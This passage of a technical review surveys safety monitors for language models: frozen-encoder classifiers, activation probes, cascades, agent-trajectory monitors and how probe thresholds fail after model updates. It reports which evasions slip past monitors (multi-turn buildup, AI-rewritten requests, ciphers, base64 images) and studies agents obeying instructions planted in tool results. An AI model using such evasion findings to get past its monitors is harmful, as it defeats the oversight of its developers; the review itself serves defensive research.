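Tuning the encoder added 6.7 points on Hateful Memes and 3.1 on HarMeme over a frozen encoder with the same neighbour training. But ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model did no better than a frozen CLIP with well-trained layers above it. The training method mattered about as much as which weights were trained.

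The results on unfamiliar memes are more relevant to a working monitor. When the LoRA-tuned model was trained on Hateful Memes and tested on HarMeme, its own head scored 0.579, barely above chance. The team then replaced the head's prediction with a vote among the most similar labelled examples from HarMeme's training set, which raised the score to 0.888 without changing any weights. The embeddings could separate the new kind of harm, but the head was still using the definition learned from Hateful Memes. In the other direction, from HarMeme to Hateful Memes, voting raised the score from 0.595 to 0.771, so the embeddings themselves transferred less well.

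*Learn Before You Judge* (September 2026) reports the best results so far on three public meme benchmarks. It warns that training a model to classify memes and explain its decisions at the same time can produce worse results than simple fine-tuning. Its method teaches the model background knowledge first, then classification, and adjusts the boundary between hateful and harmless memes last.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that Harm-P, a widely used benchmark of memes about US politics, contains many duplicates that appear in both the training and the test data. A model can do well on those by memorizing them, so scores on Harm-P are less trustworthy.

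### Finding copies of a new trend

TikTok uses a method close to voting by labelled neighbours when a harmful trend appears. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a few "seed" videos from the trend. Moderators supply some seeds, and software finds others by looking for dense clusters of embeddings or by checking which past seeds led to mostly correct matches. Each new video gets a score equal to its highest cosine similarity to any seed. Depending on the score, the system may send the video for review or restrict it. The system adjusts the seeds and thresholds as results come in. Single-vector retrieval has limits when a system must return arbitrary combinations of items, but this should matter less here because videos from one trend already resemble each other.

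TikTok trained the encoder to group videos by type of risk, so although it is frozen when a trend arrives, it is not general-purpose. Training used 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, and took 20 days on 32 GPUs. It pulled together the embeddings of videos with the same type of risk and pushed apart those of similar-looking videos with different labels. On four moderation tasks, between 69% and 89% of the encoder's top 200 matches were correct. The figures were 9% to 56% for a model trained on the same videos with CLIP's method, and 65% to 82% for one trained with MoCo, another method that uses no labels.

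Liang and colleagues tested retrieval on 25 trends, using 5% of each trend's videos as seeds:

| System | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 0.853 | 40.5 |
| Retrieval, pictures only | 0.962 | 86.9 |
| Retrieval, pictures and text | 0.996 | 94.5 |

The comparison favours retrieval, because the classifier had seen no examples from these trends. For a trend of 20,000 videos, 5% is 1,000 labelled examples, enough to train a new head. Liang and colleagues did not test a head trained on the same seeds and embeddings, which would have been a fairer comparison. The seeds were also chosen at random, so they represent a trend better than the first few videos a moderator finds.

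In live use, adding retrieval increased moderation actions by 10.3% without a significant change in TikTok's other key measures. On three trends with 120 to 225 videos each, retrieval found 96% to 100% of the videos, while the classifier found 1% to 2%. The paper does not explain how the team counted the videos in each trend, and the totals would leave out any video that every check missed. It also gives no false-positive rate for these trends. It is easier to accept that TikTok can respond to a new trend within a day, when updating a classifier took five days on average. TikTok puts the reduction in operating costs at over 80%.

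### One head for many languages

LionGuard 2 handled Chinese and Malay after training on almost no text written wholly in either, which suggests that its encoder represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, look for this property on purpose. They feed a language model English sentences and their translations, and compute for each layer

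U = (average cosine between translations) − (average cosine between unrelated sentences).

A small neural network takes the embeddings from the layer with the highest U, averaged over the tokens. In Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, this was layer 57. The same method was used with pictures and captions in one multimodal model, and with speech and transcripts in another. All the embedding models stayed frozen.

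Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English prompts into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers, such as shifted alphabets, and trained a classifier on about half of the resulting 73 versions. Its accuracy averaged 86% on natural languages and 73% on ciphers. On languages left out of training, it was 82% accurate, compared with 75% for PolyGuard, a guard model fine-tuned on the same languages. The classifier detected 91% of the harmful requests in a spoken set and averaged 95% on harmful pictures paired with questions. It caught only 0.4% of requests shown in pictures as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, probably because the underlying model could not read them.

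The accuracy figures favor monitors that raise many alarms. A HarmBench classifier in the comparison evidently flags almost nothing. It scores under 0.3% on nine of the 13 text collections and between 39% and 50% on the other four. The nine must therefore consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would score close to 100% on them. On the four mixed collections, OmniGuard scored 69% to 77%, and PolyGuard as released beat it on each by one to three points. OmniGuard's lead in the averages therefore comes from the other nine, which hardly measure false alarms.

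The choice of layer mattered on those mixed collections. Layer 57 averaged 73.4%, compared with 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. But Verma and colleagues tried only four layers, so U may have identified a good region rather than the best layer. U may also be a poor guide for choosing between encoders. OpenAI's encoder aligned Malay and Tamil with English less closely than two of the other encoders did, yet LionGuard 2 scored best with it.

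With fewer than five examples, OmniGuard's accuracy at detecting harmful requests hidden in program code also rose from about 50% to almost 100%. The head seems to have needed only a few examples to recognize harm, but it may instead have learned to tell two kinds of writing apart, because the harmful examples came from a collection of instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments. Other prompt classifiers have learned similar shortcuts.

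### Reshaping stored text embeddings

Developers who have already stored millions of text embeddings can train a small network to rearrange them. *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (Shen, Su and colleagues, August 2026) describes one such method, which turns a frozen vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 64. Part of the network preserves general content, and another compares the text with a learned reference vector, or prototype, for each label. Training moves the vectors of texts with the same label closer together and penalises the network when a text is not closer to its own label's prototype than to any other by a set margin.

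On a collection of online comments with one toxic comment for every 25 harmless ones, the team measured weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size:

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Never raising an alarm (calculated) | 0.943 |
| Frozen encoder, centre loss | 0.952 |
| Frozen encoder, prototype method | 0.953 |
| Another encoder, LoRA | 0.959 |
| Another encoder, full fine-tuning | 0.965 |

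Harmless comments dominate this score so much that a monitor which never raises an alarm gets 0.943. The F1 for toxic comments alone is more useful. With a logistic regression head, it improved from 0.396 on the original embeddings to 0.493 on the rearranged ones, which is still poor for a monitor. Centre loss, an older and simpler technique that pulls each text's embedding towards the middle of its class, matched the new method within the margin of error. The tuned models used a different encoder, so their lead doesn't show how much freezing alone affects performance.

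The method's largest advantage was in predicting star ratings from product reviews, where it scored 0.727 and the best simpler method scored 0.628. When the team retrained the complete method for other tests, it scored only 0.569 in one and 0.622 in another, so the 0.727 may depend on an unusually good training run.

Shen and colleagues say that their method does not replace fine-tuning, and that their datasets stand in for narrow tasks and do not measure general safety or fairness. They also warn that the prototypes can concentrate biases from the training labels, and that false alarms may suppress harmless speech in minority dialects.

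### Labels that depend on policy, dialect and context

LionGuard 2's labelling instructions define hate by the traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect. Sexuality is not among them, so an attack on gay people counts as an insult, not hate. On a platform that protects sexuality, a head trained on these labels would misclassify the attack however good its encoder was. Mei and colleagues' two main meme datasets use Facebook's definition of hate instead. An F1 score measures agreement with one set of labelling rules, not whether a platform wants to enforce those rules.

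LionGuard 2's training set excludes texts on which its three labelling models disagreed. Excluding them improved the scores, but disagreement between labellers is informative, and moderators most need help with borderline comments. The three models can also agree on a reading that Singlish speakers would reject.

An overall false-positive rate can hide unequal treatment of dialects. Suppose 5% of harmless posts are in a minority dialect, and a monitor wrongly flags 10% of those posts but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is still just under 1%. To find the problem, a builder has to measure the rate separately for each dialect, on posts labelled by people who speak it.

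Missing context sets a harder limit, because neither fine-tuning nor a larger encoder can supply information that is in the surrounding post. If moderators would judge the same meme harmful in 30% of the posts that use it and harmless in the rest, a monitor that receives only the meme will be wrong on at least 30% of those posts. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tests the effect of context on 2,455 memes, giving each model the meme alone and then with the post that accompanied it. Before training a monitor, a builder can ask moderators to label a sample of memes with and without their posts and count how many labels change.

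## Monitors that read a language model's own activations

A monitor built on a chatbot's activations can use the whole conversation, because the chatbot must process all of it to answer. Reusing those activations also takes very little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-weight model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. A probe can also score each token as the model produces it, while a separate classifier has to process the token first.

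Fine-tuning this encoder would change the chatbot itself, so developers have mostly looked for improvements in the pooling, the head and the training data.

### Anthropic's test on biological weapons

In an earlier study, from 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of detecting requests for information about biological weapons. They trained each monitor on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, written by Claude models. Software had translated, encoded or otherwise transformed many of the prompts. Some of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts had been transformed in ways absent from training, and others came from people who had tried to get past an earlier safeguard.

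The team compared its probes with smaller language models fine-tuned as separate classifiers. Costs are shares of the main model's computation:

| Monitor | Assumed cost | Performance at low false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
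| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1, and then computes

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}.

The prompt's score is the highest m_t. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight in each m_t, so a short harmful passage can raise the score even in a long prompt. The team trained this probe the same way as the averaging probe and changed only how it scores new prompts, so the averaging probe's poor result came from pooling, as expected from the dilution formula.

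Unlike a linear probe, a retrained final layer can learn which earlier tokens to draw on and can combine features nonlinearly. Retraining only this layer worked nearly as well as full retraining, and retraining more layers showed no clear trend, so the frozen layers below it had evidently kept most of the relevant information.

The partly retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss, measured on data like the training set, than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. A builder who chose between designs by validation loss would probably have rejected the partly retrained ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

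The added question in the table asks the model whether the text contains harmful biological information, and the probe uses the activations at the end of the question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding a question consistently improved detection on benchmarks the probes were not trained on. Even a question that just asked for A or B, without stating a criterion, improved the ranking of inputs. Stating the criterion added precision at low false-positive rates. The tests covered only single prompts, without tool calls or longer conversations. A question also takes extra computation, and Anthropic estimates that this probe needs 30 times as much as the others.

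### Pooling designs for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an averaging probe mostly on short prompts, and it missed 99% of the cyberattack requests in very long ones. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because the activations of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. The team therefore looked for pooling designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

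One existing design, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token. A small network turns each token's activation into a vector y_j. The probe then learns a vector q, which sets the weights, and a vector v, which sets the scores:

score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j).

The full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v. The probe works well on short prompts, but the weights are shares of a fixed total. Suppose each of ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The ten tokens have 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.1% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

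The team's MultiMax design drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned vectors v_h:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Harmless tokens can no longer dilute a harmful one, but a single odd token can now raise the score. A windowed design is a compromise. It computes the weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. With a_j = exp(q·y_j), the score is

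max_t [ Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j ], where both sums run over j = t − 9, …, t.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written instruction to classify the prompt. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

| Test prompts | Linear, averaged | Attention | MultiMax | Windowed attention | Attention, also trained on long prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
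|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Very long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Conversations over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten by an AI model | 47.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
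| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 19.7 |

Both new designs fixed the misses on long prompts without being trained on any. But MultiMax raised false alarms on 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 learned vectors flagged 82% of them. The team set the threshold using short prompts, which may partly explain the false alarms, because the highest token score tends to rise with length even in harmless text. Setting the threshold on long harmless prompts would require running the model on them but no further training.

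More varied training data also solved the problem. With the encoder frozen in both cases, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks when its training data lacked long prompts and 1.3% when the data included them.

The design of the probe mattered far more than its random starting point. In typical training runs, the best design had an overall error of 0.025, while the averaging probe had 0.064. Picking the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the error by only 0.003. Google also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the team kept two, both of which use maxima much as MultiMax does. The better one performed about as well as the windowed probe.

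### The shifts that stayed unsolved

No probe in the table handled long conversations well. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, although its training data included synthetic examples of them. It also missed 42% of the requests that an AI model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of each, so the text apparently contains evidence that the probe does not use. However, some of Flash's advantage comes from flagging more conversations overall, since it also raised more false alarms on harmless security conversations.

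We can't tell from these figures whether the encoder is at fault. Linear probes with a moving average missed only 5% of the attacks in conversations but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Every false-alarm rate is a multiple of 1/61, so the test seems to have included only 61 harmless conversations, and the windowed probe's 11.5% would be seven false alarms. For each shift, Kramár and colleagues give error rates at one threshold and no AUROC. A better threshold for conversations or more realistic training examples might help, and both are easier to try than fine-tuning Gemini.

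### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a more expensive one on the cases that need it. If the first stage costs C₁, the second stage costs C₂, and a fraction f of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average cost is

C₁ + f·C₂.

If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, as Anthropic estimates, and a classifier as large as the main model checks 5% of prompts, together they use 5.1% of the main model's compute. Running the classifier on every prompt would use 100%. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues found that the best cascades cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

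Their cascade treats every prompt below the first threshold as harmless, so the second stage cannot catch harmful prompts that the probe misses. If the probe sends 95% of harmful prompts to the classifier and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90% overall. Google's version has two thresholds. The probe clears low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to Gemini.

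Google's cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. It could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost. Sending prompts to the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro instead was no better at any cost. The 8% figure is only a rough guide because the error bars are wide and Kramár and colleagues used the test results to find the best share.

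Adding a weaker monitor can improve on a stronger one used alone, as both companies' cascades did in some settings. Anthropic's team attributes this to the monitors making partly independent errors. The probe clears many harmless prompts that the larger classifier would have flagged, and only a few harmful ones that the classifier would have caught.

### Anthropic's later cascade

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a cascade that monitors whole exchanges between user and model for harmful content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the activations of every layer at once. The training labels apply to entire exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score of the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

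The team changed the training loss to avoid this. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get z_t, and minimised

Σ_t w_t · loss(y, z_t), with w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where y is the label of the whole exchange. The highest-scoring stretches get nearly all the weight. A harmful exchange therefore needs only one high-scoring stretch, while any high-scoring stretch in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. Both the averaging and the weighting improved detection, and together they worked best.

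The team set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe caught harmful exchanges nearly as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, missing about 1.4% of them. Probes on fewer layers did worse. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other monitors did, so a threshold set on general conversations can produce disproportionately many false alarms for scientists.

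For live use, the probe screened all exchanges and sent those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The final score for these is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, it would have sent about 55,000 to the classifier and refused 500. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first system.

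OpenAI has also added activation monitors. In its account of preparing the Astra model, it mentions "activation classifiers" introduced with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. According to *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, an alarm pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it may continue. The commentary gives no error rates for these classifiers.

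A cascade can also run inside a single probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe on the averaged activations z and adds terms of the form λ(u·z)^k, with k = 2, 3 and so on. The monitor computes the next term only if the current score is uncertain. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, this approach matched the performance of computing every term, while using only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. On some categories of harm, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over the linear probe. These terms work much like the multiplicative heads of Lee and Kondor. But since z is an average, they cannot recover the signal from a short passage that averaging has diluted.

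### What the developers' reports can show

Developers can test monitors on real traffic and on models whose internals outsiders cannot access. Their most useful results are comparisons that change only one thing, such as replacing an average with a moving average, or training an attention probe with and without long prompts. Secrecy about the model affects these comparisons less because both versions use the same secret data and encoder.

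The cost figures are less certain. Anthropic's 2025 study does not disclose the true costs and uses illustrative numbers for the probes and the retrained layer. One layer costs far less than a whole model, but the 4.25% figure is not reliable. The team acknowledges that the small classifiers might also have done better with more training data, which would reduce the advantage of reusing activations.

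Error rates from different companies are not comparable, because each company chose its own harms, prompts and thresholds. Google's tests draw partly on private user traffic, so outsiders cannot repeat them, but Google also ran tests on open models and public datasets. In those tests, ordinary attention probes did very well when the training and test data were alike, so the windowed design is mainly useful when prompts in deployment are longer than those in training.

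Live traffic shows how many alarms a monitor raises but not how many harmful exchanges it misses. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% roughly caps the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. It can't be used to estimate misses, because nobody labelled the exchanges that passed.

The choice of baseline also affects how good a new system looks. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. But the technical paper lists 0.073% for the earlier design and 0.036% for a two-stage cascade without a probe. By those figures, adding the probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth and slightly increased refusals.

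The evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat is also thin. People Anthropic asked to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in about 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would be expected to find about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't indicate improvement.

### Linear probes against LoRA on invented facts

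The developers' studies contain little about LoRA, but Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared it with linear probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their monitors are designed to detect invented names, dates and citations in a model's answers. Claude, with web search, labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not, and each one's score is that of its highest-scoring token.

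The table gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false-positive rate, for two Llama models:

| Test answers | 8 billion weights, linear | 8 billion weights, LoRA | 70 billion weights, linear | 70 billion weights, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854, 59% | 0.894, 68% | 0.867, 65% | 0.905, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.856, 58% | 0.896, 68% | 0.873, 65% | 0.906, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918, 76% | 0.965, 91% | 0.948, 86% | 0.983, 95% |
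| Mathematics | 0.845, 57% | 0.885, 69% | 0.864, 69% | 0.875, 65% |

LoRA raised AUROC in every case and recall in all but one. On long answers, a gain of about 0.04 in AUROC meant catching another 6 to 10 of every 100 invented items. The training data included no medical answers or mathematics, so the benefit extended beyond the kinds of questions seen in training.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of layer. Obeso and colleagues normally attached the probe 95% of the way through the model, and other studies have found stronger signals in the middle layers. LoRA can train the earlier layers to carry the information forward, while a linear probe can only use what is still present at its layer. Trying linear probes on several layers first would be a fairer test of whether the encoder needs tuning.

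The training data had a larger effect than LoRA. Linear probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, no matter how many short examples they had. Short answers are much cheaper to label, so a builder might train only on them and wrongly blame the encoder for the result.

Noisy labels limit how precisely these differences can be measured. When the team planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. Some apparent misses and false alarms are therefore labelling mistakes. LoRA could also gain by learning the labelling system's biases, though its large gain on trivia, where each question has a known answer, suggests this is not the main source of its improvement.

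LoRA's side effects were controllable. The team added a penalty to the training loss for changing the model's predictions of the next token:

total loss = (1 − λ) × (probe loss) + λ × (change in predictions).

With λ = 0.5, the smaller model's AUROC on long answers was 0.890, so it kept about nine-tenths of LoRA's gain. A judging model preferred its answers to the original model's in 52.8% of comparisons, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. This suggests a developer can tune a chatbot for monitoring without obvious harm to its answers, though one small model and a few tests can't rule out subtler changes.

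The team judged that even the LoRA monitors were not ready for use. At a 10% false-positive rate, a monitor would wrongly flag about five names and dates in an answer with 50 correct ones. When the team made a model decline to answer whenever the monitor gave an alarm, achieving a meaningful reduction in false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

### Agents that act through tools

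An agent is a language model that can search, edit files, send messages or run programs. A monitor for agents has to judge a trajectory, the full record of requests, actions and results, because an action may be harmful only in context. For example, an agent might pay an invoice that the user only asked it to review.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested whether guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, could recognise unsafe tool use. They used pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions, but in one of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. The guards' own outputs ranked the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance. But a linear direction in their middle layers ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and one in general-purpose models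 ranked up to 98% correctly. When the researchers removed the same information from a tool the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction was not just detecting a shorter description.

Here, a frozen encoder clearly holds information that its original output leaves out. The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content, so a head trained only on harmful messages would probably not detect unsafe actions.

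Jiao and Anderson then trained heads on frozen models using six collections of trajectories. The encoder was a separate copy of Qwen3 or Llama that processed the finished record, so the method works even when nobody has access to the agent's own activations. It does need an extra run of that encoder. They also fine-tuned the same encoders in full on the same data. The scores are macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories:

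| Monitor | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, linear probe on one layer | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Frozen, head on several layers | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, then head on several layers | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Frozen linear probe, collection absent from training | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| Frozen head on several layers, collection absent from training | 65.7 | 63.5 |

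Full fine-tuning scored about four points higher than the single-layer probe, but using several layers closed almost all of that gap. Comparing tuning with only the single-layer probe would therefore have overstated its benefit. On a collection absent from training, the scores fell by about 20 points, and the best open guard scored 61.1. Each collection defines unsafe differently, which explains some of the drop. The heads may also have learned the style of each collection, as the monitors in the cleaned-prompt study learned wording. The comparison with full fine-tuning used only familiar collections, so it doesn't show which method would do better on new ones.

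### From a good AUROC to a usable alarm

Monitors for agents also get many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − 0.95^n,

or 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the rate per step must be about 0.5%. An AUROC calculated over single steps gives little idea of how the monitor will do at that rate.

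In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that used activations from a small Qwen agent that had just received a tool result with planted instructions, to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each task had ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attempt was unsafe. If those tasks are independent, the true detection rate is very likely below 8%. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

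Ten attempts per task is a harsher test than most agents would face. Gao had also set 40 unsafe tasks as the minimum for a firm conclusion. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with features of the text caught 64% and 72% of harmful cases at the 5% setting. Their AUROCs, 0.957 and 0.935, were not much higher than that of the monitor that caught nothing.

Gao also calculates how many harmless tasks a builder needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m tasks happened to score below the top fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

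m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

Setting a 5% limit on false alarms requires 59 harmless tasks, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, too few for even a 10% limit. The tasks must also resemble those in use, and the right threshold can change when the developer updates the model. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as new tasks, so a log with thousands of steps may still contain too few tasks to set the threshold.

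## What happens to a monitor when the encoder is updated

Developers replace their models often, but a monitor's head doesn't change by itself. After an update, the head applies its old weights and threshold to the new embeddings. Monitors that use a supplier's embeddings, as LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's, have the same problem. If the supplier trained the new encoder from scratch, its vectors may have a different number of dimensions, or the same coordinate may stand for something else, and the old head is useless. In most updates, the developer only trains the existing model further, so the old head still partly works, which makes a failure harder to notice.

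### Same ranking, different false alarms

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
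|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same in all three rows. A builder who checked only AUROC after the update would miss both a ninefold rise in false alarms and the loss of half the monitor's detections.

### Eighteen measurements on public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 16 updates of open language models with up to 9 billion weights. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model's activations, averaged over tokens, to detect harmful prompts, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They repeated the test for two of the updates on a second collection of prompts, for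 18 measurements in total.

The first phase covered seven updates. In six of them, a developer turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The seventh was a new version of a base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine measurements in this phase. The second phase covered nine updates, mostly to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six.

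These are six of the 18 measurements:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, instruct models | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
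| OLMo 2, later training step | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 measurements. The last row shows the most dangerous result for a safety monitor, because the monitor missed far more harmful prompts while raising fewer alarms, and the drop in alarms could look like an improvement.

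The counts are less certain than the largest effects. In four of the ten measurements where false alarms doubled, the range over the random splits includes ratios below two. Shire and Kim also had no written selection rule for the first phase, but they fixed one for the second before they had any of its scores. In the first phase, the instruction-following models received raw prompts without the formatting used in a real chat. The lower count in the second phase may therefore come from the formatting or the choice of updates, so it doesn't show that later updates are safer.

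How the monitor pools tokens can reverse the direction of the failure. When Shire and Kim used the last token's activations instead of an average, no second-phase update doubled false alarms, and two more updates cut them by at least half. They also reselected the layer for that test, so pooling may not be the only cause.

Safety training seems to shift a monitor's scores more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA for 25 steps. At the worst-affected layer, training on general instructions raised the false-positive rate to 1.6 times its target, and training on safety examples raised it to 21 times. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Each figure comes from one training run, but builders should probably not assume that a short fine-tune won't degrade a monitor.

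### A check that needs no labels

To check a monitor after an update, a builder can keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold and run them through the new model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ the same after it, and T the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

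In the example above, raising every score by 1 gives G = 9.2. Shire and Kim raise a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. They tested this rule on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer from the first phase. The rule caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on a fall in AUROC caught 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

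Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well, catching 94% and clearing 89%. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold, so chance can easily change the count. Storing several thousand would make either check more reliable.

The formula uses the spread as well as the mean because real updates do more than shift the scores. In the second phase, Shire and Kim used the new mean and spread of the harmless scores to estimate the change in the false-positive rate. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in 90% of 63 cases, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone.

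### Resetting the threshold

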